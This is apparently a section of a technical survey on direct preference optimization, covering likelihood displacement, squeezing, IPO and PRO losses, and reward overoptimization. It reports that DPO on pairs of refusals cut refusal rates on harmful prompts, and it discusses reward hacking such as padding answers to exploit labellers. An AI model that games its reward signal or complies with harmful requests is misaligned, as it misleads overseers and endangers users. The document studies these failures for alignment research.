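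During DPO, all of these responses lost probability, in an order that matched the decomposition. The rejected response fell faster than its rephrasings, which fell faster than rephrasings of the chosen response, which fell faster than the chosen response itself. Neither set of rephrasings appeared in the training data. Since nothing in the probing set gained probability, the lost probability must have gone to responses outside it.

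To find where the probability went, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. They call these tokens the greedy output. The total log-likelihood of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. By comparison, SFT had raised the log-likelihood of the chosen response itself from −130 to −90.

A rise of 50 multiplies the joint probability by about 5 × 10²¹. However, the greedy output is not a text the model would write, because each token follows the words of the chosen response rather than the previous greedy token. The measurement shows that the model's predictions became much more concentrated along the chosen response. Squeezing predicts this, but any other process that concentrates predictions would also raise the figure. Most developers would also train for fewer than eight passes.

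Two further results support the squeezing explanation. The researchers ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, and the tracked responses lost probability faster after longer SFT, which makes the model's distribution more concentrated. They also tried including both the chosen and the rejected responses in SFT, so that the rejected ones would be more likely when DPO began. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than the ordinary one, winning 47% of comparisons according to both ChatGPT and Claude. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. The other responses also lost probability more slowly, and the greedy output gained less. Other remedies, such as the one in *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), change the loss to weaken the push on rejected responses.

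### Why the chosen answer should gain

The squeezing proof covers only pushing the rejected response down, but DPO also pushes the chosen response up. If both responses are one token long and every token has its own independent logit, the chosen response always gains probability.

Both tokens follow the same prompt, so the model's probabilities cancel in the DPO gradient, as described earlier. This leaves +1 on the chosen token's logit and −1 on the rejected token's, each multiplied by the update weight. The other logits do not change. Since only the chosen token's exponential grows, its probability must rise.

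Suppose a labeller prefers C to D. Pushing down D alone would take C from 0.09 to 0.056, as in the table above. With the pull on C included, a step of size one gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Before | After "C over D" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.610 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.174 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.213 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.003 |

C's probability more than doubles, while A's falls, although squeezing alone would have raised it. The pull on the chosen answer cancels the squeezing effect here. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this cancellation but argue that squeezing still dominates when the two responses have different contexts, as they do for most tokens once two long responses have diverged.

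Actual DPO runs often differ sharply from the "C over D" example. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, the chosen response's implicit reward rose briefly under DPO and then fell steadily. Several earlier studies reported similar declines in text models and attributed them to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, long responses or the preceding SFT. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon likelihood displacement and showed that it occurs even with a single prompt and one-token answers, so something other than response length must be able to cause it.

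### Displacement with one-token answers

The missing factor is that the logits are not independent. A language model condenses the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called an unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. When DPO changes the hidden embedding to favor one token over another, it moves the embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding points partly in that direction.

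A simplified example shows how this can reverse the intended effect. Suppose the hidden embedding is a single number that stands for agreement, and the unembeddings are +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". A labeller prefers "No" to "Never". The difference between their unembeddings is −1 − (−2) = +1, so training moves the hidden embedding towards agreement.

| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
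|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| No | −1 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Never | −2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The log-likelihood gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, so the DPO loss has fallen. But the most likely answer is now "Yes". The labeller preferred a mild refusal to a strong one, and the direction that leads from the strong refusal to the mild one continues toward agreement.

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this for a model in which training can adjust the hidden embeddings and the unembeddings freely. The chosen token tends to lose more probability when its unembedding has a large inner product with the rejected token's, and when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. In the single-token case, the changes to the unembeddings always raise the chosen token's probability, so displacement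 occurs only if the changes to the hidden embedding lower it by more.

They tested the prediction on the Persona dataset, which asks a model whether a statement is something it would say. After one epoch of SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single randomly selected prompt, with β at 0.1. The chosen token's probability often rose sharply in the first few steps and fell later. The table gives the largest fall between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts, so the first figure in each row is the probability just before that fall, not at the start of training. In four of the six rows, the chosen token still had a higher probability at the end of training than at the start.

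| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Notable gains by tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

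How bad the outcome is depends on which responses gain probability, not on how much the chosen one loses. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" almost disappeared, but other spellings such as "yes" took its place. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the chosen and rejected words meant similar things.

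These experiments show that DPO can move a model towards the opposite of the chosen answer, but in two settings longer training mostly reversed this catastrophic shift. With OLMo-1B and "No over Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. After 25 steps, nearly all the gains were in versions of "no" that begin with a space, and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens that had gained most in any run. With Llama-3-8B, "No", "Never", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" each appeared among the top gainers after five steps in only one of five runs. By the end, "Sure" had gained in all five runs.

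The results also show why displacement and squeezing are different effects. Just before the chosen token's largest drop in probability, that probability averaged at least 0.65 in every row of the table, so the token was usually the model's most likely output. Squeezing would have raised its probability further. The arrangement of the tokens' vectors can explain why the probability fell instead.

### Longer responses and the CHES score

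In a response of many tokens, the model computes a new hidden embedding at each position. Razin and colleagues found that displacement in this case also depends on the inner products between the two responses' embeddings. In the exact formula, each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Most coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined, and they set them all to 1 to get a score that is easy to compute.

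The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let u be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the chosen response, and v the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = u · v − u · u

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score's second term reflects how strongly the chosen response reinforces itself. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and no training.

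To test whether CHES scores predict how much probability chosen responses lose, the researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by score. They formed groups of 512 pairs at the lowest scores, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest scores, then trained three models with DPO on each group separately. In all three models, the higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen responses lost. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen responses gained probability. Results on AlpacaFarm were similar.

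Neither edit distance nor the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. Earlier work had proposed edit distance, the amount of text that must change to turn one response into the other, as the cause. The claim that similar responses cause displacement is therefore too vague to be useful. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point in its overview of the literature, where several studies attribute displacement to similarity but measure similarity differently.

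CHES also partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to u · v. The rejected response was often the longer one in pairs with high scores and the shorter one in pairs with low scores. Length might explain some of the relationship between CHES and displacement, because displacement was measured by total log-likelihood, which can change more in a longer response. Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version of CHES to select data.

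### When training to refuse produces fewer refusals

The most serious example of displacement comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many harmful requests, to refuse more. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and sampled two responses to each from the model being trained. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, they used a reward model to choose.

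After one pass of DPO, the models refused far less often.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training aimed only to make the models refuse, so the usual tension between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

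Because the models were already fairly cautious, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training on such a pair, like training on "No" over "Never", teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, and both can lose probability to a response that complies. Choosing at random between two responses of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences were not the cause.

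Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs where both responses were refusals and pairs where neither was. Refusal rates fell in both cases. The drop is unsurprising when neither response was a refusal, because the chosen responses comply with harmful requests. The drop after training on pairs of refusals is stronger evidence for displacement, because every chosen response was a refusal.

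They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal. DPO on this subset raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

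The full training set had only about 370 prompts, so the filtered set had fewer than 20 pairs. Training on so few pairs changes a model less, which would help preserve its refusals regardless of what the pairs contained. The small number of pairs would not by itself explain why refusals became more common than before training. In another test, the researchers used human-labelled pairs from the benchmark, each with one refusal and one non-refusal. The chosen responses gained probability and the refusal rate did not drop, but that run used a fifth of the learning rate, so the comparison is not exact.

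This experiment is also hard to explain by squeezing, because the model had just sampled both responses, so the rejected ones were not especially unlikely. On-policy pairs avoid the very unlikely rejected responses that make squeezing worst, but they can make displacement more likely, because two responses from the same model are often alike.

### When displacement does no harm

A chosen response with a log-likelihood of −100 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. No user will ever see that exact text from the model, so a drop to −120 makes no practical difference in itself. The effect on the model's quality depends on which responses gain probability. If the probability moves to other wordings of the same answer, or to better answers, the model is no worse.

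This is probably the usual case when developers train a model to be generally helpful. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved instruction following in many released models even though displacement is widespread, and conclude that such displacement may often need no remedy. A falling chosen log-likelihood is therefore a reason to sample and read some responses, but it does not by itself show that training has failed.

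The risk is greater when only a few responses are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and links this to the small number of correct responses. Probability that leaves a correct solution is likely to go to a wrong one, since there are many more of those. A chosen and a rejected solution that differ by a single digit also share most of their text, which is the kind of similarity that matters for displacement. Refusals carry a comparable risk for a different reason. There are many ways to refuse, but the alternative is to comply with the request, which the training was supposed to prevent.

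Pushing responses down also has benefits that pulling others up does not. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that training only on correct answers to multiple-choice questions hardly reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong answers. Models also trained on wrong answers identified them more accurately, and in one phase of training each wrong example improved the model much more than a correct example did. Near misses had the most influence. The paper's method compares the likelihoods of a few given answers, so it does not show what happens to free text when training pushes a response down. But the results suggest that removing the push altogether would discard useful information.

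### Comparing the explanations

The explanations differ in when they predict a fall in the chosen response and where they expect the probability to go.

| Explanation | The chosen response falls most when | The probability goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | the rejected response is very unlikely and the chosen one is not the model's favorite | the model's most likely output |
| Similar embeddings | the model represents the two responses in similar ways | responses that align with the difference between the two |
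| Unnormalized reward | the loss does not constrain the pair's total probability | responses outside the pair |

The last explanation comes from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026). The term with Z(x) cancels in the derivation of DPO, which removes any direct control over the total probability of the two responses. The paper therefore adds a term that encourages the model to conserve this total. The DPO loss does nothing to oppose displacement because it depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, but it would also allow both responses to gain probability. The lack of normalization therefore explains why displacement is possible, but not why the chosen response loses probability in a particular case.

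Squeezing and embedding similarity can each be that cause, and the two explanations are compatible. In Ren and Sutherland's decomposition, K is large when the rejected response resembles the chosen one, so the downward push affects the chosen response more strongly. They describe Razin and colleagues' conclusions as consistent with their own. Squeezing best explains why predictions became so concentrated in off-policy training, where the chosen response was seldom the model's most likely response. In the one-token and refusal experiments, squeezing should have been weak or should have raised the chosen answer's probability, so embedding similarity best explains those results.

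Neither explanation predicts the text of a long response well. Razin and colleagues derived a formula for how fast any response gains or loses probability, but they say it is generally hard to describe which kinds of response will gain. They chose yes-or-no answers and refusals partly because good outcomes are easy to tell from bad ones in those cases.

### Removing one side of the training

The proofs about squeezing describe a single update, but the effect of the push may change over thousands of updates. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the push's role at different stages of DPO in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?* (later retitled *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*). They call the pull on chosen responses positive learning and the push on rejected ones negative learning.

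They first trained a model to the end and collected its responses to a separate set of prompts. Then, at each earlier checkpoint, they computed the gradient that would make those final responses more likely and the gradient of positive or negative learning. If the inner product of the two is positive, that type of learning was moving the model towards its final responses.

At the beginning of training, positive learning moved a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model towards its final responses, while negative learning worked against this movement. From around step 3,500, negative learning also moved the model towards those responses, and after about step 5,500, positive learning worked against them. The two gradients stayed similar in size throughout, so the change was in their direction. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same reversal between steps 120 and 150.

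Wang and colleagues suggest that squeezing explains the later phase. As the model improves, pushing down rejected responses strengthens the outputs it already favors, and these become its final responses. The measurements fit this idea but do not test it directly. They also cannot show whether the final responses are good, because they use those same responses as the point of comparison.

The reversal also appeared when the Qwen3 model sampled new pairs from itself before every update, although this result comes from one training run.

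Wang and colleagues tested whether the opposing parts were harmful by removing them. They first trained without negative learning during the early phase, up to step 3,000 for Pythia and step 120 for Qwen3. They also continued training without positive learning from a late DPO checkpoint, at step 6,000 for Pythia and step 180 for Qwen3. Both changes reduced performance or made training unstable, so a push that works against the model's eventual responses can still help. The researchers interpret this as regularization, in which early negative learning keeps the model from relying too heavily on the chosen responses and late positive learning keeps the push on rejected responses from ruining the model.

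None of the tests removed negative learning late in training, when it should be concentrating the model's predictions, and this is the case that matters most for squeezing. The early test also measured the model only while negative learning was absent, so it does not show whether a model could recover once negative learning resumed.

Shifting gradually from positive to negative learning worked better than ordinary DPO at several settings. The win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-5.5, rose from 72.1% to 83.6–87.9% for Qwen3 and from 67.1% to 69.5–77.5% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. These rates are not corrected for length, so longer responses may account for some of the gain. In Pythia, two of the three schedules shown led to a marked decline late in training, when negative learning had largely taken over.

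## Overfitting and reward hacking when the reference stops restraining the model

Developers penalize a model for departing from the reference model because their reward estimates are reliable only near the responses that people compared. The penalty does not always keep the model close to the reference, and researchers use four overlapping terms for the problems that result.

A model overfits when it matches the recorded labels more closely than the evidence supports, and so does worse on pairs outside the training set. It drifts when its probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a change that may be good or bad. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward signal, for instance by padding answers because labellers often chose the longer one. In overoptimization, the score keeps rising during training while true quality falls. This is an example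 of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure loses its value once people make it a target.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list reward overoptimization as a near-synonym of reward hacking. Distinguishing the two still helps with diagnosis, because each problem needs a different measurement. Held-out pairs reveal overfitting, and KL divergence measures drift. Detecting overoptimization requires a quality measure not used in training, and identifying reward hacking usually requires reading the responses. Held-out loss can miss a decline in quality, as it did with the Pythia model that Chen and colleagues trained, which got worse while its loss on held-out pairs was still falling.

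DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and the score that rises during training is the implicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, therefore consider reward hacking poorly defined for DPO and similar losses. Instead, they look for a drop in quality as the KL divergence from the reference model grows.

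### When one response wins every comparison

As described earlier, unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap, so the posterior gives the losing response zero probability, whatever its prior probability. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) based an argument against DPO on this fact in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Raising β does not restore the response's probability, because an infinite gap divided by any finite β is still infinite. The closer the labels are to unanimous, the less the KL penalty restrains the model.

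People seldom agree completely, but datasets often make them look unanimous because most contain only one label per pair. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer B to A in the four-answer example, where the prior odds of B to A are 0.29. If one rater judges the pair and picks B, then B has won 100% of its recorded comparisons with A. Even with three raters, all three would agree 52% of the time.

| β | Final odds of B to A, 80% of labels for B | Final odds, one label for B | Odds if training stops at a loss of 0.01, one label for B |
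|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | infinite | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.1 | infinite | 28 |
| 0.1 | 300,000 | infinite | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

With one label, β affects how far the model has moved at any given loss, but not where training would eventually end. Real training always stops at a loss above zero, so β still affects the result.

A response that never wins loses all its probability in the same way. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to be the more common case, since a small dataset includes most of its responses only once or twice. They also consider it a safety problem, because the model should stay close to the reference where it has little data.

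"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF should overfit less than DPO, although the two share an objective. Developers regularize RLHF's reward model, so it never fits an infinite reward gap between two responses, and the KL penalty has only a finite reward to outweigh. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

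### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the use of log-odds as the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first response. This gap has no upper limit, and an increase in p from 99% to about 99.3% raises it as much as an increase from 50% to 60%. Their alternative, IPO, uses the probability itself.

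Let μ be the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset, and let p(y ≻ μ) be the average probability that raters prefer y to a response drawn from μ. IPO's objective is to maximize

average p(y ≻ μ) over the model's responses − τ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient τ plays the role of β. The exact solution has the same form as before, with π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(p(y ≻ μ) / τ). Write h for the growth in the log-likelihood gap between two responses since training began. Taking logarithms for y and y′ and subtracting gives

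h = [log π(y) − log π(y′)] − [log π_ref(y) − log π_ref(y′)] = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)] / τ

Since both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, h cannot exceed 1/τ.

Developers do not know p(y ≻ μ), but they can replace it with recorded labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that, averaged over pairs drawn from μ, fitting h to the right-hand side by least squares is equivalent to fitting it to I/τ, where I is 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise. Each comparison counts twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the squared error is (h − 1/τ)². With the rejected response first, h changes sign and the label is 0, so the squared error is h². The average of the two equals (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, which gives

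IPO loss = (log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) − reference margin − 1/(2τ))²

The loss is zero when the gap has grown by exactly 1/(2τ), and it rises if the gap grows further. For "B over A", a τ of 0.1 sets a target growth of 5, which would raise the odds of B to A to 42. A τ of 1 sets a target growth of 0.5, which would raise the odds only to 0.47, so A would remain more likely.

A single label can still give IPO the wrong target. If many raters prefer B to A by 80 to 20, the average loss at τ = 0.1 is lowest when the gap has grown by 3. If only one rater labels the pair, the target is 5 when that rater prefers B and −5 when they prefer A. IPO limits the size of the resulting error but does not detect it.

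Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the DPO and IPO losses on a toy problem with three answers and one label for each pair, in which the first answer beat both others. Over 18,000 updates, DPO moved all the probability to that answer at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large. The experiment confirms the mathematics, but in ordinary training a model sees each pair only once or a few times. The researchers acknowledge that early stopping can curb this kind of overfitting.

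*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also attributes overoptimization in DPO to an unbounded implicit reward that can dominate the KL term. However, bounding the reward with a finite target can leave a wrong initial ranking in place, as described earlier.

### What a pairwise loss leaves open

IPO controls the relative likelihood of two responses, but not how likely either one is. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the same is true of DPO. In the four-answer example, two very different models fit the label "B over A" equally well.

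| Answer | Reference model | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

In both models, B is 0.8 times as likely as A, so both have a DPO loss of 0.64 at β = 0.1. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.11 and 3.4. The second model nearly always answers D, which appears in none of the preference comparisons. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) uses the term "likelihood underdetermination" for the fact that such different models can have the same loss.

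Rafailov and colleagues give a smaller example with three responses, where one label prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the probabilities of those two responses have changed by the same factor. A model that starts with all three equally likely can therefore reach the lowest loss by splitting its answers between the first two, or by moving almost all its probability to the third. The contradictory labels only ensure that the loss has a minimum it can reach, and with a single label the probabilities of the first two responses could still rise or fall together.

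The IPO proof that the solution is unique assumes that the data distribution includes every response the reference model could give. No real dataset meets this condition, and the next section discusses how close a dataset has to come.

Training may not reach such solutions even when the loss permits them. With an independent logit for each answer, as described earlier, the chosen answer always gains probability. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network on a toy task, choosing among three actions at each step. They first trained it on one sequence with supervised learning, then on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and SLiC (a loss that has zero gradient once the reward margin reaches 1) all moved substantial probability from the labelled sequences to sequences outside the data.

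### Restoring the missing part of the regularizer

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* locates the cause in a part of the DPO loss that is easy to overlook. For one pair with reward margin m, the loss can be rewritten exactly as

−log σ(m) = log 2 − m/2 + KL(½ ‖ σ(m))

The last term is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability σ(m). The term −m/2 pushes the margin up with a constant strength of ½. The divergence is smallest at m = 0, where it is zero, and it pulls the margin back towards that point with strength σ(m) − ½. This pull approaches ½ but never reaches it, so a single label drives the margin up without limit. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen response, the push drops to 0.3 and the two balance at m = log 4, or about 1.39.

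The paper proves more generally that if training could compare all possible responses, the DPO gradient would split into two parts. An "optimizer" would raise the likelihood of responses that win more than half their comparisons, and a "regularizer" would pull the implicit rewards of all responses towards one another. Implicit rewards are all equal only when the model matches the reference, so the full regularizer would restrain every likelihood. In actual training, the regularizer covers only the labelled pairs. It keeps the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair close to each other, but nothing keeps them close to those of other responses.

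The proposed method, PRO, accounts for the unlabelled responses with little computation by treating them all as one "hyper response", whose probability is whatever the labelled responses leave over. For preference pairs, one version of PRO amounts to DPO plus imaginary comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. Raising the chosen response's probability too far or lowering the rejected one's too far would break these ties, so the loss has a finite optimum even with a single label. For the label "B over A", with β at 1 and equal weight on labelled and unlabelled responses, the optimal probabilities are 0.48 for A, 0.40 for B, and 0.12 for C and D together.

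At PRO's optimum, the labelled responses have the same probabilities as they would with the full regularizer. PRO cannot distinguish among the unlabelled responses, which the paper considers a minor problem because their total probability is fixed and most of them start out very unlikely. But when responses are long, that total is almost exactly 1 before and after training, so fixing it does little to stop one bad unlabelled response from taking a large share. PRO mainly keeps the labelled responses near their reference likelihoods.

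In tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate fell substantially. With PRO, response length and win rate stayed near their initial values. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, was told to value conciseness, so part of DPO's decline may be a penalty for length. Responses can also grow longer for reasons other than underdetermination. KTO, a loss that uses single responses marked desirable or undesirable, should not have that problem, but its average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6.

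When each method used its best β to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the pairwise version of PRO scored 20.2 on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, and DPO scored 18.4. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO scored 19.2. DPO scored slightly higher on ARC, a set of science questions.

### Overoptimization curves

The classic measurements of overoptimization used models that are small by current standards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the expense of human labels by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They optimized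 with two methods, PPO without a KL penalty and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell as optimization against the proxy continued. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

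The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they increased n to 60,000. A 6-billion-parameter language model peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one, which suggests that the peak's position depends more on the quality of the proxy than on the model optimized against it.

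Random errors in the proxy would not necessarily produce the fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average, though by less than their scores suggest. The fall requires some other kind of error, such as overrating text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in direct losses. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO kept the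 models closer to the reference than the other losses, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

These results only partly support the IPO argument. A bounded target did help, but with weak regularization, the largest models usually performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data. Training had not yet used any pair twice, so repeatedly fitting the same labels cannot explain the decline. A feature shared by many pairs might explain it. If the longer summary nearly always wins, the labels are nearly unanimous about length, and each new pair pushes the model further toward longer summaries.

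Adding a length penalty to DPO did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so length did not fully explain it. Neither the loss nor reward accuracy predicted the win rate among models of the same size, so developers could not use either to find where the win rate peaked.

### How far a model can safely move

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold score but did not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

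standard deviation of the rewards × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here p is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The bound combines two limits. A model that stays close to the reference cannot make good responses much more likely, however accurately it can identify them. And M comparisons include at most 2M responses, so the labels cannot guide the model to anything better than the best of those. A KL budget much larger than log(pM) therefore allows no further gain and risks overoptimization.

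They tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and training sets of M = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 candidates. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the strongly diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. With p at 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the theoretical bound by only 37%.

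Aouad and colleagues found similar results when they reweighted the 8,192 responses by the posterior formula, which gives the exact solution that KL-regularized training approximates. Poor training alone therefore does not explain the limit on useful optimization. They did not train a language model against the proxies or use human labels, so the rule for the KL budget remains untested under ordinary conditions.

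### KL penalty or early stopping

A developer can limit drift with a KL penalty or by stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues compared the two by varying the penalty's coefficient during reinforcement learning, with a language model and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the coefficient. A penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping earlier would have. At a given distance, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

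The KL-regularized optimum scores higher on the proxy because it has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance from the reference. A model stopped partway through training may owe some of its distance to changes that the proxy does not reward. The optimum's extra proxy reward is useful only if the changes that produced it also improve the actual quality of the outputs.

The researchers warned that the result could depend heavily on training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the model from a recent version of itself, so the runs without a KL penalty were still partly restrained. The researchers could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

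Even if early stopping and a penalty give the same quality at the same distance from the reference, early stopping requires a reliable measure of true quality during training. With a penalty, the model can settle at some distance without being stopped, but someone still has to choose a coefficient that makes it settle at the right distance.

In DPO, β restrains the model less directly, because the loss never measures the divergence on responses that the model generates. In one PRO experiment, researchers discarded 99% of the desirable responses in HH-RLHF and trained a Pythia model with β set to the best value for the full data. The model repeated meaningless tokens and won only 5.6% of comparisons. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 did not solve the problem, but increasing the weight of the explicit regularizer from 2.5 to 17.5 raised the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% for the full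 dataset. The imbalance was extreme, and the experiment used separately labelled responses instead of pairs, so the result may not hold for DPO on ordinary preference data.

Adjusting the penalty for each pair may also help. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one such method, ε-DPO, which at its best outperformed DPO with its fixed β.

### Dropping the reference model

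Removing the reference model from the loss might make little difference if it restrains the trained model so imperfectly, but the evidence is indirect. The main reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues had no penalty towards the reference, and the gold score still rose considerably before it fell. Liu, Liu and Cohan found clearer harm from removing the reference in DPO, since their Mistral model scored lower and wrote longer responses without it.

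SimPO has no reference model either, yet it beat DPO in the comparisons by Meng and colleagues, so other parts of a loss can make up for the missing reference. Dividing by length removes one easy way to raise the reward, and a low learning rate or a short training run limits drift whatever the loss. SimPO can still drift too far, as its falling scores at high target margins showed.

Chen and colleagues varied the reference model's influence directly, but they measured ranking accuracy and win rate, not how quality changed with KL divergence. No one appears to have published the decisive test, which would train the same model with and without the reference in the loss and compare quality at equal KL divergence.

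## Pairs the model wrote and pairs written by others

A preference loss constrains a model only on the responses in its training pairs, so it matters whether the model would write similar responses. Developers sample on-policy pairs from the model they are training and get off-policy pairs from other models or from people.

Pairs the model wrote can have a much higher prior likelihood than pairs written by others. Cai and colleagues measured the likelihood of incorrect programs under a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model just after SFT. The average log-likelihood per token was −0.09 for the model's own programs and −0.38 for those written by a 0.5-billion-parameter model. For a 250-token program, the totals would be about −22 and −96.

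The model will practically never write a program with a log-likelihood of −96. A label on that program can still change what the model writes, but only through parameters it shares with more likely programs. Off-policy pairs are also more likely to cause the squeezing effect, which is most harmful when the rejected response is very unlikely.

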